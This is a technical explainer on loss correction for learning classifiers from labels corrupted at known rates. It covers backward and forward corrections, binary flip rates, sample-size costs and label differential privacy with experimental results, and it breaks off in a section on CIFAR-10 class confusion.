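# Loss correction: training on corrupted data when the corruption process is known

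## What a corrected loss has to achieve

Loss correction is a family of machine learning methods for training a model on data that a random process has altered. Most work on it concerns classifiers, which learn from labelled examples, because labels are often wrong. Labels from cheap sources such as non-expert annotators and search-engine queries can be unreliable, and *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) cites estimates that 8.0% to 38.5% of labels in real datasets are corrupted. If the person training the model knows how often each true label turns into each wrong one, they can leave the labels as they are and change the loss function, the score that training minimizes, so that training on enough corrupted data leads to the model that clean data would have given.

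*A Theory of Learning with Corrupted Labels* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2018) gives the example of someone who wants to predict an expert's diagnoses from patients' symptoms but has only the diagnoses of the expert's apprentices. The goal is still to do as well as the expert. Suppose, for illustration, that the apprentices miss 30% of ill patients and wrongly call 10% of healthy ones ill, whatever the symptoms.

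### The basic terms

A loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction is for a given label. The zero-one loss is 1 for the wrong class and 0 for the right one. Classifiers that output probabilities usually train on cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the observed label. If a model gives "ill" a probability of 0.8 and "healthy" 0.2, the loss is 0.22 when the label is "ill" and 1.61 when it is "healthy".

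Risk is the expected loss over a whole distribution of cases. If 5% of a clinic's patients are ill, a rule that calls everyone healthy has a zero-one risk of 0.05. Nobody has the whole distribution, so training minimises the empirical risk, which is the average loss over a finite sample (3 errors on 50 patients give an empirical risk of 0.06). The learner chooses from a set of predictors called a model class, such as all rules that separate ill from healthy patients with a straight line on a plot of temperature against heart rate.

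The class posterior is the probability of each class given the input. If 60% of the patients with a particular chart are ill, the class posterior for that chart is 0.6 for "ill" and 0.4 for "healthy". A model class is well specified if it contains the true class posterior.

A loss is proper if its expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, and strictly proper if it is lowest only then. Cross-entropy is strictly proper. For the chart above, its expected value is 0.673 at a prediction of 0.6, the true probability, and 0.984 at a prediction of 0.9. The absolute difference between the prediction and the label (1 or 0) is not proper. Its expected value for this chart is 0.6 − 0.2q at a prediction of q, which is lowest at q = 1, so training on it would push the prediction toward 1 instead of 0.6.

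The training data come from the corrupted distribution, but the model will be judged on the clean distribution, here patients with the expert's diagnoses. Every model therefore has a clean risk and a corrupted risk.

A noise kernel (also called a Markov kernel) gives, for each clean data point, the probability of every corrupted version of it. *Corruptions of Supervised Learning Problems* (Iacovissi, Lu and Williamson, 2023) uses the example of criminal records, where rearrest stands in for reoffending. In its made-up numbers, a reoffender escapes rearrest with probability 1/10 if Black and 1/5 if white, and people who did not reoffend are never arrested. The kernel therefore depends on the input, which includes race, as well as on the label.

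When the noise touches only the label and depends only on the true class, the kernel shrinks to a table, the transition matrix T. Its entry T_ij is the probability that true class i shows up as label j. For the apprentices it is:

| | Observed "ill" | Observed "healthy" |
|---|---|---|
| Truly ill | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Truly healthy | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Each row sums to 1. Van Rooyen and Williamson, and Iacovissi and colleagues, write the transpose, with true classes as columns, which matters when comparing formulas. Noise is symmetric if every class has the same chance of error and errors spread evenly over the other classes. It is asymmetric if some confusions are more likely than others, as when annotators mistake a dog for a cat more often than for a fish.

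### From clean probabilities to noisy ones

Write y for the true label, ỹ for the observed one and x for the input. An observed label j can come from any true class i, so the law of total probability gives

P(ỹ = j | x) = Σ_i P(ỹ = j | y = i, x) · P(y = i | x).

If the noise depends only on the true class, the first factor is T_ij whatever x is, and the sum becomes

P(ỹ = j | x) = Σ_i T_ij · P(y = i | x).

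In matrix form, the noisy posterior is the transpose of T times the clean posterior. The transpose appears because the probability of noisy label j is a weighted sum down column j of T, over the true classes that could have produced that label. If the noise also depends on the input, the same formula holds with a separate matrix for each x.

For the chart with a clean probability of 0.6, ill patients contribute 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 to the observed label "ill" and healthy ones contribute 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, for a total of 0.46. In general, a clean probability η becomes an observed probability of 0.1 + 0.6η. A model that learns the apprentices' labels perfectly will therefore give this patient a 46% chance of being ill and predict "healthy", which is wrong for about 60% of such patients, whereas predicting "ill" would be wrong for about 40%. More data of the same kind won't help, since 0.46 is the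 true probability that an apprentice labels this chart "ill".

If positives are flipped at rate a and negatives at rate b, a patient whose true probability of illness is η has a noisy probability of b + (1 − a − b)η. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) shows that this crosses one half where η equals (1/2 − b)/(1 − a − b). For the apprentices, that is 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, so the predictions are wrong for exactly those patients whose true probability of illness lies between 1/2 and 2/3.

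Correction is impossible when a + b = 1, because the noisy probability is then b for every input and the noisy labels carry no information about the true ones.

If we know T, we can recover the clean probability η from the noisy one. Solving 0.46 = 0.1 + 0.6η gives η = 0.6. Alternatively, we can leave the model unchanged and classify a patient as ill whenever the noisy probability exceeds 0.4, which corresponds to η = 0.5. With more than two classes, multiplying the noisy posterior by the inverse of the transpose of T recovers the clean posterior.

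Recovering the clean posterior from the noisy one requires an accurate transition matrix T. *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (2019) gives a five-class example in which the true matrix recovers a clean posterior with the fourth class on top, at 0.30. Changing two entries of the matrix, a total difference of about 2%, puts the third class on top instead. The noisy posterior already ranked the fourth class first, at 0.281 against 0.239 for the third, so in this example a slightly wrong correction was worse than none.

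Symmetric noise does less harm because it leaves the likelier class likelier. If labels flip at the same rate σ in both directions, a clean probability η becomes σ + (1 − 2σ)η, which equals one half when η does and increases with η as long as σ is below one half. The noise does move probabilities closer to one half. At a flip rate of 0.2, a clean probability of 0.9 that a patient is ill becomes 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74. A doctor who treats only above 0.8 would then withhold treatment, even though the predicted class is still "ill". Whether correction changes the predicted class or only the confidence therefore depends on the transition matrix T.

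*Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018) proves the matching theorem for large samples. If the flip rates are equal and below one half, a method that becomes optimal at predicting noisy labels as data accumulate also becomes optimal at predicting true ones.

If label noise leaves the ranking of the classes unchanged at every input, a learner that can represent the noisy posterior, or at least get the noisy decisions right, can still learn the correct decisions. Small model classes can fail badly under the same noise. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) cites earlier work in which even mild symmetric noise left linear models close to random guessing. A restricted learner has to compromise between inputs, and noise can change which compromise has the lowest risk.

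### Equal risk or equal minimiser

A corrected loss replaces the original loss when the learner trains on corrupted data. Natarajan and colleagues distinguish three quantities: the empirical risk of the corrected loss, which the learner can compute on the observed sample; the corrupted risk of the corrected loss, which the empirical risk approaches as the sample grows; and the clean risk of the original loss, which is what ultimately matters. More data alone cannot connect the corrupted risk to the clean risk, so the correction has to.

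A corrected loss can meet one of two standards. If the correction is unbiased, every model's risk on corrupted data under the corrected loss equals its risk on clean data under the original loss. Backward correction, which multiplies the vector of losses (one per class) by the inverse of T, meets this standard. A classifier-consistent correction guarantees only that the model with the lowest corrupted risk also has the lowest clean risk, though the risks themselves may differ. Forward correction, which passes the model's predicted probabilities through T before comparing them with the observed label, is classifier-consistent for strictly proper losses if the model class is rich enough. Patrini and colleagues describe its guarantee as "weaker than unbiasedness".

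The unbiased standard implies the classifier-consistent one, because two risks that agree on every model are the same function and so have the same minimisers. Iacovissi and colleagues add the condition that some model in the class attains the minimum. The argument works for any model class, however small or badly chosen.

The reverse does not hold, because knowing where a function is lowest leaves its values everywhere else open. The chart with clean probability 0.6 gives a small demonstration. Here are the average cross-entropies of three predictions, first on the expert's labels and then on the apprentices' labels with forward correction, which turns a prediction q into 0.1 + 0.6q before scoring it:

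| Predicted probability of "ill" | Clean risk | Corrupted risk, forward-corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.802 | 0.739 |
| 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.690 |
| 0.85 | 0.856 | 0.736 |

Both columns are lowest at the true value, 0.60, so a learner that can choose 0.60 will do so in both cases. The correction is still biased, because an unbiased one would reproduce the clean column on average over the noise, and the two columns differ. If the model class held only 0.35 and 0.85, the learner would choose 0.35 with clean data and 0.85 with forward-corrected data, which would flip the diagnosis.

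This is why whether the model class is well specified matters much more under the weaker standard. Forward correction meets only that standard, but it needs no matrix inverse, which Patrini and colleagues found important in practice.

*Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* calls an estimator "risk-consistent" if its value on noisy data converges to the clean risk as the sample grows, and an algorithm "classifier-consistent" if its learned classifier converges to the optimal clean one. Noise tolerance is a looser property. Under the definition that *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) adopts, it requires only that the minimisers of the clean and noisy risks classify the same share of inputs correctly, so their predicted probabilities may be quite different. For example, plain cross-entropy with a rich enough model is noise-tolerant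 under symmetric flips below one half, but it can still predict a probability of 0.74 where the correct value is 0.9.

### Where the idea came from

*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) began the study of random label flips in learning theory. Its learner, who might be a customs official trying to recognise smugglers, sees examples whose labels have each been flipped independently with some probability below one half. At one half, the labels would carry no information about who is a smuggler.

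Picking the rule that disagrees least with the noisy labels still works, given enough examples. If a rule is wrong on a fraction d of cases and the flip rate is σ, it disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate of d(1 − σ) + (1 − d)σ = σ + d(1 − 2σ). The true rule has d = 0, so its rate is the lowest as long as σ is below 1/2. At a flip rate of 0.2, a rule that is wrong on 10% of cases disagrees with 26% of the labels, and the true rule disagrees with 20%. Noise narrows the gap from 10 points to 6, so the learner needs more examples to detect it.

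No correction is necessary there, but counting disagreements means minimising the zero-one loss, which Angluin and Laird also showed is intractable in general. Practical methods instead minimise smoother, convex losses, which do not in general share the zero-one loss's tolerance of noise. In 2009 Stempfel and Ralaivola proposed an unbiased replacement for one of these, the hinge loss, but gave no theoretical guarantees for the heuristics they used to minimise it. In 2013 Natarajan and colleagues gave a general recipe, called the "method of unbiased estimators", for binary labels that flip at different rates in the two classes, with bounds on the clean risk of the result. Van Rooyen and Williamson find the method implicit in work by Kearns from 1998.

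*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) extended the equality of clean and corrupted risk to flip rates that vary with the input. Patrini and colleagues applied corrected losses to deep networks with many classes and named the backward and forward corrections in a 2016 paper, usually cited by its 2017 conference date. Van Rooyen and Williamson replaced the inverse of T with any matrix that undoes T, which allows observed labels of a different kind from the true ones, such as lists of candidate labels.

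The most general treatment so far is by Iacovissi and colleagues (first version 2023, current version May 2026). They use noise kernels to describe corruption of labels, inputs or both, and prove that any change from one data distribution to another can be represented by some kernel. In their analysis, label noise changes only the loss. When the inputs are noisy, the corrected loss has to depend on the whole model, not just on its prediction at a single point.

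## Binary labels flipped at known rates

Natarajan and colleagues worked out the correction for the simplest kind of label noise. Each example has one of two labels, which is flipped at random with a probability that depends only on the true label. A positive label becomes negative with probability a, and a negative label becomes positive with probability b. The learner knows both a and b. The apprentices fit this description, since they miss ill patients at a rate of a = 0.3 and call healthy patients ill at a rate of b = 0.1.

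### Two equations in two unknowns

For one patient and one prediction, the original loss has two possible values, ℓ(+) if the patient is ill and ℓ(−) if the patient is healthy. The learner has only the apprentice's label, so it can't determine which value applies. But it can use two new values, ℓ̃(+) when the apprentice writes "ill" and ℓ̃(−) when the apprentice writes "healthy", chosen so that their average over the apprentice's random errors equals the original loss for the patient's true condition.

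If the patient is truly ill, the apprentice writes "ill" with probability 1 − a, so the average charge is right when

(1 − a) · ℓ̃(+) + a · ℓ̃(−) = ℓ(+).

If the patient is truly healthy, the condition is

b · ℓ̃(+) + (1 − b) · ℓ̃(−) = ℓ(−).

Multiply the condition for ill patients by 1 − b and the one for healthy patients by a, then subtract. The terms in ℓ̃(−) cancel and leave (1 − a − b) · ℓ̃(+) on the left. Eliminating ℓ̃(+) in the same way gives the other unknown:

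ℓ̃(+) = [(1 − b) · ℓ(+) − a · ℓ(−)] / (1 − a − b)

ℓ̃(−) = [(1 − a) · ℓ(−) − b · ℓ(+)] / (1 − a − b)

This is the backward correction for two classes. The coefficients on the left of the two conditions are the rows of the transition matrix T, so solving them means multiplying by the inverse of T, which also works for larger matrices.

For the apprentices, 1 − a − b is 0.6, and the formulas become

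- 1.5 · ℓ(+) − 0.5 · ℓ(−) for a patient labelled "ill",
- 1.167 · ℓ(−) − 0.167 · ℓ(+) for a patient labelled "healthy".

Averaged over the apprentices' mistakes, the corrected loss equals the loss on the true label. For a truly ill patient, ℓ(+) gets a weight of 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.167 = 1 and ℓ(−) gets −0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1.167 = 0. For a truly healthy patient, ℓ(+) gets 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.9 × 0.167 = 0 and ℓ(−) gets −0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1.167 = 1.

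If a model gives "ill" a probability of 0.8, its cross-entropy loss is 0.22 for the label "ill" and 1.61 for "healthy". The corrected losses are −0.47 if the apprentice writes "ill" and 1.84 if the apprentice writes "healthy". For an ill patient, the corrected loss averages 0.7 × (−0.47) + 0.3 × 1.84 = 0.22, the same as the original loss for "ill".

The derivation works for any loss ℓ with finite values, because for a given patient and prediction the loss enters only as two numbers, one for each label (the lemma in the paper assumes a bounded loss). It also doesn't depend on how the prediction was made, so the equality holds for every patient under every model. Averaging over patients then shows that the corrupted risk of ℓ̃ equals the clean risk of ℓ. The correction is therefore unbiased for any model class, provided that the rates are correct and the flips depend only on the true label.

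When a + b = 1, the noisy labels carry no information, and the two conditions conflict unless ℓ(+) = ℓ(−). For example, if apprentices miss 70% of ill patients and wrongly call 30% of healthy ones ill, both conditions have the same left side, 0.3 · ℓ̃(+) + 0.7 · ℓ̃(−), but one requires it to equal ℓ(+) and the other ℓ(−). When a + b > 1, the conditions can both be met again, because labels that are wrong more often than chance still carry information. Natarajan and colleagues assume a + b < 1.

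### The price in data

The corrected loss has the right average but a wider spread. Subtracting one formula from the other gives

ℓ̃(+) − ℓ̃(−) = [ℓ(+) − ℓ(−)] / (1 − a − b),

so the gap between the two possible charges grows by exactly 1/(1 − a − b). In the example above it goes from 1.39 to 2.31. With clean labels an ill patient would always contribute 0.22 to the training loss. With the apprentices' labels the same patient contributes −0.47 or 1.84, and only the average over many patients settles down to 0.22.

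To turn this into a guarantee, Natarajan and colleagues use the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which a loss can change as the model's output changes. If the original loss has constant L, the corrected one has at most

L_ρ = L · (1 + |a − b|) / (1 − a − b).

For the apprentices that is 1.2/0.6, or twice the original. The bound on the learned model then reads, with probability at least 1 − δ,

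clean risk ≤ lowest clean risk in the model class + 4 · L_ρ · R + 2 · √(log(1/δ) / 2n).

Here n is the number of training examples and R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the model class can fit labels chosen by coin toss. For linear models with bounded weights and inputs, R shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. To cancel an increase in L_ρ, the learner therefore needs more examples by the square of that increase:

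| Flip rates a, b | 1/(1 − a − b) | L_ρ relative to L | Examples needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.6 times |
| 0.2, 0.2 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 2.8 times |
| 0.3, 0.1 | 1.67 | 2 | 4 times |
| 0.4, 0.4 | 5 | 5 | 25 times |
| 0.45, 0.45 | 10 | 10 | 100 times |

These multiples come from an upper bound, so a particular problem may need fewer examples. They agree with the counting argument from Angluin and Laird's setting, where a flip rate of 0.2 shrank the gap between a good rule and a bad one from 10 points to 6. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of examples, so detecting the smaller gap takes (10/6)², or about 2.8, times the data.

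The last term of the bound, as printed, does not contain the noise rates. However, the inequality used to derive the bound normally multiplies that term by the range of the loss, and the range of the corrected loss also grows with the noise. The table therefore describes the whole bound better than one would expect from the formula.

### Losses that go below zero or stop being convex

The corrected loss in the example was −0.47, although ordinary losses are never negative. Because an apprentice who writes "ill" is sometimes wrong, the formula subtracts a correction for the expected errors. When the model already agrees strongly with the label, this correction is larger than the loss itself, so the result is negative.

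For cross-entropy this has a neat form. Suppose the model outputs a score t, and the probability of "ill" is 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Cross-entropy as a function of the score is called the logistic loss, and its two values differ by exactly t: ℓ(−) = ℓ(+) + t. Putting this into the correction for the apprentices gives

- ℓ(+) − 0.5 t for an observed "ill",
- ℓ(−) + 0.167 t for an observed "healthy".

The correction therefore only adds a linear term to the loss. For an observed "ill", ℓ(+) approaches zero as the score t rises, while −0.5t keeps falling, so the corrected loss has no lower bound.

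The correction does no harm on average, but it can on a finite sample. Suppose several patients share a chart, and apprentices label a fraction s of them ill. The average corrected loss for that chart is lowest where the predicted probability is (s − 0.1)/0.6, the same formula that recovers the clean probability from the noisy one. If s is 0.46, this gives 0.6. If s is 0.8, it gives 1.17, which is not a probability, and the training loss falls without limit as the model's score grows. In most datasets each input appears once, so s is 0 or 1. A model flexible enough to treat every patient separately can then push its training loss to minus infinity by fitting every label, including the wrong ones. Linear models with bounded weights can't do this, and Natarajan and colleagues work out specific results for these models. Several later methods keep the corrected loss from going negative.

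An optimiser can't get stuck in a poor local minimum of a convex training loss, but the correction can destroy convexity because it subtracts one convex function from another. The hinge loss, which support vector machines use, is max(0, 1 − t) for a positive and max(0, 1 + t) for a negative. The corrected version for an observed positive is 1.5 · max(0, 1 − t) − 0.5 · max(0, 1 + t). Its slope is −1.5 below t = −1, −2 between t = −1 and t = 1, and −0.5 above t = 1. The corrected loss is not convex, because its slope decreases at t = −1 and the slope of a convex function never decreases.

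The paper shows that the corrected loss is convex if the original loss is convex, is twice differentiable almost everywhere, and has the same second derivative for both labels at every score. For either label, the corrected second derivative is the original one multiplied by (1 − a − b)/(1 − a − b), which is 1. The logistic, squared and Huber losses (the last is a squared loss that turns linear for large errors) all meet the condition. The logistic loss meets it because its values for the two labels differ by a linear function of the score, which has a second derivative of zero.

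With the hinge loss, the training loss is non-convex, but on a large sample it stays close to the clean risk, which is convex. Natarajan and colleagues therefore propose minimising the largest convex function that lies below the training loss. They prove that the result is nearly optimal, but note that the function is difficult to compute in general. Non-convexity is not a problem if the learner updates its model after each example arrives, because then only the average loss has to be convex.

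### What happens without a correction

Training without correction avoids the need for extra data, but it adds a penalty to the loss. *Binary classification with corrupted labels* (Lee and Barber, 2021) derives this penalty for symmetric noise, where every label flips with probability σ. The expected loss on noisy labels is 1 − 2σ times the sum of the clean risk and the penalty, which is the model's average loss on labels chosen by a fair coin, weighted by 2σ/(1 − 2σ). The weight is 0.67 at σ = 0.2 and 4 at σ = 0.4.

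For the zero-one loss, the penalty is one half whatever the model predicts, so it doesn't affect which model has the lowest loss. This is why Angluin and Laird needed no correction. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) reaches the same conclusion from the corrected loss, which under symmetric noise is the zero-one loss shifted and rescaled to (ℓ − σ)/(1 − 2σ). For the logistic loss, the penalty is smallest at a score of zero and grows in both directions, so it pulls every predicted probability toward one half.

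That pull can be useful. If a straight line separates the two classes perfectly, logistic regression on clean labels has no best solution, because larger weights always lower the loss. A few flipped labels give it one. Lee and Barber's upper bound on the excess risk is smallest when the flip rate is on the order of √(d log n / n), where d is the number of inputs and n is the number of examples. With 10 inputs and 100,000 examples, that is roughly 3%, ignoring constants. Beyond that level, the bias outweighs the benefit. A learner with few examples and a little symmetric noise may therefore do better with the plain loss, or should at least add some regularisation when correcting the loss.

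### Weighting the labels

Natarajan and colleagues' other method leaves the loss convex. It builds the shifted decision threshold (a noisy probability of 0.4 for the apprentices) into the training, by making errors on observed positives cost 1 − α and errors on observed negatives cost α, with

α = (1 − a + b) / 2.

For the apprentices α is 0.4, so the loss is 0.6 for contradicting an "ill" label and 0.4 for contradicting a "healthy" one. This makes sense because apprentices who write "ill" are usually right, but many of the patients they label "healthy" are ill.

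The paper proves that for any classifier the weighted error rate on noisy labels equals (1 − a − b)/2 times the clean error rate, plus a constant that doesn't depend on the classifier. For example, the chart with a clean probability of 0.6 has a noisy probability of 0.46. Predicting "healthy" for it has a weighted noisy risk of 0.6 × 0.46 = 0.276 and a clean risk of 0.6. Predicting "ill" has a weighted noisy risk of 0.4 × 0.54 = 0.216 and a clean risk of 0.4. In both cases the weighted noisy risk is 0.3 times the clean risk plus 0.096.

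In practice the learner replaces the zero-one loss with a convex one and keeps the weights. Any convex loss, including the hinge loss, stays convex under positive weights. The weighted loss also keeps the original Lipschitz constant. Noise still loosens the bound on the clean error rate, because the bound divides by (1 − a − b)/2.

Weighting corrects the predicted class but not the probability. Weighted logistic regression on the apprentices' labels would give the chart above a probability of 0.276/(0.276 + 0.216) = 0.56 instead of 0.6, and a patient whose true probability is 0.9 would get 0.73. The backward correction recovers 0.6 and 0.9. With a small model class, the two methods may also favor different models, because the corrected loss ranks models exactly as the chosen loss would on clean data, while the weighted convex loss isn't guaranteed to.

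*Cost-Sensitive Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2018), a longer version of the paper, extends the weights to cases where the two errors are not equally bad. If a doctor should treat only patients whose true probability of illness is above δ, the right weight is α = b + (1 − a − b) δ. For δ = 0.8 and the apprentices' rates, that is 0.58. No adjustment for noise is needed if the learner wants the highest average of two accuracies, one on ill patients and one on healthy ones. The best rule then predicts "ill" whenever a patient's risk is above the overall rate of illness. Noise changes the patient's probability and the overall rate by the same formula, so the same patients stay above the threshold. In a clinic where 5% are ill, the apprentices label 13% as ill, and a patient with a 5% risk has a 13% chance of the label "ill".

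### How the methods did in tests

Natarajan and colleagues flipped training labels and measured accuracy against the true labels. On an artificial dataset that a straight line can separate, training with the corrected logistic loss gave 98.5% accuracy when 40% of the labels in each class were flipped.

They then tested on six small benchmark datasets, averaging over three training/test splits. The table gives the accuracy of the corrected logistic loss, then that of a support vector machine with label weights. The "larger class" column, calculated from the class counts, is the accuracy of always guessing the more common class.

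| Dataset (cases) | Larger class | a = b = 0.2 | a = 0.3, b = 0.1 | a = b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer (263) | 71% | 70.1 / 67.9 | 70.1 / 67.8 | 67.8 / 67.8 |
| Diabetes (768) | 65% | 76.0 / 66.4 | 75.5 / 66.4 | 65.9 / 65.9 |
| Thyroid (215) | 70% | 87.8 / 94.3 | 80.3 / 92.5 | 83.1 / 66.3 |
| German credit (1,000) | 70% | 71.8 / 68.4 | 71.4 / 68.4 | 67.2 / 68.4 |
| Heart (270) | 56% | 83.0 / 61.5 | 84.4 / 57.0 | 57.0 / 54.8 |
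| Image (2,086) | 57% | 82.5 / 92.0 | 82.6 / 89.3 | 63.5 / 63.5 |

The comparison included three earlier noise-tolerant algorithms. At the two milder noise settings, the corrected logistic loss had the best score or tied for it in eight of twelve cases. At 40% flips, it did so in only one of six cases, where it tied with the weighted machine. On four of the six datasets, its accuracy at 40% was either below that of always guessing the larger class or less than two points above it. This is unsurprising because, by the sample-size multiples, 263 cases at that noise level are equivalent to about ten clean ones.

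These results are weaker evidence about known noise rates than they seem, because Natarajan and colleagues did not give the methods the true rates. They chose the rates that scored best on held-out noisy data. They also report 88.5% accuracy at 40% flips on a two-dimensional dataset called "banana", against 90.8% without noise. But the flip rates there were equal, so α is 1/2 and the method was an ordinary support vector machine. The result is good evidence that symmetric noise does little harm to a flexible model, but it doesn't show that the correction helps.

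In another test, the algorithms used rates that were wrong by 0.1 to 0.4, and accuracy mostly stayed close to its level with the true rates. Part of the reason may be that the best threshold on the noisy probability, (1 − a + b)/2, depends only on the difference between the rates. If both rates are too high by the same amount, the predicted classes don't change in a large sample. The predicted probabilities do change, but accuracy doesn't measure them.

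### Noise that someone chose

Outside such experiments, the flip rates are usually guesses. The main exception is data scrambled on purpose to protect privacy. One way to do this is randomised response, a survey technique that Stanley Warner published in 1965. Someone asked about tax evasion, for example, uses a private random device to decide whether to give the true answer or its opposite. The interviewer can't tell whether any single answer is true, but knows the odds of a flip and can estimate the overall share of evaders. *BlockRR* (Liu and Ding, 2026) describes randomised response as a common way to protect training labels.

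Differential privacy is the modern measure of such protection, and label differential privacy applies it to labels alone. It suits cases where the label is secret but the inputs are not. For example, the inputs might be the adverts a person saw, and the label whether they bought anything. In the local form, each person randomizes their own label before anyone else sees it. For a chosen parameter ε, no report may be more than e^ε times as likely under one true label as under another.

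For a yes-or-no label, let p be the probability of reporting the truth. A "yes" then has probability p if the truth is yes and 1 − p if it is no. The rule requires p/(1 − p) ≤ e^ε, and the most accurate report that still satisfies it has equality, so

p = e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

In randomized response with privacy parameter ε, the flip rates a and b both equal 1/(1 + e^ε), so the factor 1/(1 − a − b) becomes (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1). At ε = 1, a person reports their true label with probability 0.731, and the factor is 2.16. An observer who initially thought the two labels equally likely can become at most 73% sure of anyone's label. The corrected loss is 1.582 times the loss for the reported label minus 0.582 times the loss for the other label.

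With K classes, Liu and Ding give the probability of a true report as e^ε/(e^ε + K − 1), and each wrong class has probability 1/(e^ε + K − 1). The unbiased loss for a reported class j is then

[(e^ε + K − 1) · ℓ(j) − (sum of the losses over all K classes)] / (e^ε − 1).

The factor in front of ℓ(j) grows with the number of classes:

| ε | Two classes: true report | Two classes: factor | Ten classes: true report | Ten classes: factor |
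|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 4.08 | 0.155 | 16.4 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 2.16 | 0.232 | 6.8 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 1.31 | 0.451 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 1.10 | 0.691 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 1.01 | 0.943 | 1.07 |

At ε = 1 with ten classes, fewer than one in four reported labels is true. The mechanism is public, so the learner knows the exact corruption matrix. Correcting the loss does not weaken the privacy guarantee, because it uses only labels that are already scrambled. But *Convex Optimization with Local Label Differential Privacy* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the inputs fully determine the label, anyone with the inputs can work it out, however noisy the reports are.

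Whoever chooses the noise can choose a kind that is easier to correct for. For convex losses, Chua and colleagues compare schemes by how much worse the learned model is than the best model. Under randomised response, the known bound on that excess grows like K/(e^ε − 1). In their own scheme, each person reports a set of labels that includes the true one with probability 1/2 and each other one with probability 1/(e^ε + 1). The learner sums the gradients of the loss over all classes, weighting each class in the set by 1 − 1/(e^ε + 1) and each class outside it by −1/(e^ε + 1). The wrong classes then cancel on average, and multiplying the sum by 2(e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1) gives the true class an average weight of 1.

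The excess now grows like the square root of K. For 100 classes at ε = 1, the bound drops from about 58 to about 10, ignoring constants. Chua and colleagues also prove that for large samples no locally private method can improve on this by more than a constant factor, even one that queries people repeatedly.

Some other schemes make the labels more accurate but give up exact correction. *Deep Learning with Label Differential Privacy* (Ghazi, Golowich and colleagues, 2021) uses prior knowledge of which labels are likely. In the version that Liu and Ding describe, people report only from the k most common of the K classes, and anyone whose true class is not among them reports one of the k at random. This makes true reports more frequent, but the transition matrix then has K rows and only k nonzero columns, so no correction can recover the losses for all K classes. Liu and Ding object that the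 scheme discards the rare labels. *Label differential privacy via clustering* (2021) keeps the loss unbiased. A trusted curator groups similar examples, replaces some labels with random draws from the group's own label distribution, and releases the noisy data with a matching corrected loss, which extends Natarajan and colleagues' formula to more than two classes.

### Training on private labels

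Dufraiche, Mangold and colleagues (2026) tested the backward correction on US census data in *Learning with Locally Private Examples by Inverse Weierstrass Private Stochastic Gradient Descent*, using an income task (668,859 people) and a health insurance task (883,984). Under a total ε of 2, they randomised the labels as above and added noise to the inputs, which needs its own correction. Plain training on the noisy data settled at a higher loss than training on the real data, and more examples did not help. Corrected training came close to the real-data loss but left a gap. Averaging the models from many draws of the noise closed the gap, so it came from variance, not bias. Label noise adds variance to the corrected gradient equal to exactly e^ε/(e^ε − 1)² times the squared distance between the gradients for the two labels. The multiplier is 0.06 at ε = 3, 0.92 at ε = 1 and about 100 at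 ε = 0.1.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Preserving Conversion Modeling in Data Clean Room*, trained models to predict whether someone who clicks an advert goes on to buy, using internal Pinterest data with more than 10 billion entries. Advertisers were reluctant to reveal who had bought, so the researchers flipped the labels by randomised response. For an observed purchase, the corrected loss is cross-entropy on p · q + (1 − p)(1 − q) instead of on the prediction p, where q is the probability of keeping the label. This is the forward correction, which has a weaker guarantee than the backward correction.

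They measured ranking by ROC-AUC, the probability that the model scores a random buyer above a random non-buyer, and calibration as the ratio of predicted to actual purchases:

| Training | Change in ROC-AUC | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0 | 1.0 |
| ε = 5, no correction | −2.1% | 1.4 |
| ε = 5, corrected | −0.2% | 1.0 |
| ε = 3, no correction | −8.3% | 4.0 |
| ε = 3, corrected | −0.5% | 1.0 |

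The calibration errors are about what the flips alone would produce. At ε = 3, a label flips with probability 0.047. If a share r of clicks lead to a purchase, the purchase rate in the noisy labels is 0.047 + 0.905r, which is four times r when r is about 1.5%. The same calculation at ε = 5 gives 1.6%. A small flip rate greatly distorts the recorded positive rate when the positive class is rare. With 1.5% true buyers and ε = 3, about three out of four recorded purchases are flips.

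The loss in ranking quality needs a different explanation, because symmetric flips would not change the ranking learned by a model with unlimited data and flexibility. Here the team retrained only a small part of a large pretrained model, which limited what it could fit, and the many false purchases probably pulled it in wrong directions. The forward correction weakens that pull. For a click with a predicted probability of 1.5%, an observed purchase pushes the model's score up with a force of 0.98 under plain cross-entropy and 0.22 under the forward loss. Backward correction would push with a force of 1.04 and rely on the observed non-purchases to cancel the excess on average. At the true probability, the push averages zero under both corrections, but it is much less noisy under the forward loss.

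Privacy is fairly weak at ε = 3 and 5, and Li and colleagues report no results at ε = 1. At ε = 1, with the same 1.5% purchase rate, only about 4% of recorded purchases would be real.

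## Image classes confused according to a known matrix

With ten classes instead of two, a label can go wrong in nine ways, and some are much likelier than others. Patrini and colleagues built noise of this kind into CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. In their version, deer turn into horses, trucks into automobiles and birds into airplanes, each with probability N, while cats and dogs turn into each other at the same rate. All other labels stay correct. At N = 0.6, the part of the transition matrix T for deer and horses is:

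| | Observed "deer" | Observed "horse" |
|---|---|---|
| Truly deer | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Truly horse | 0 | 1 |

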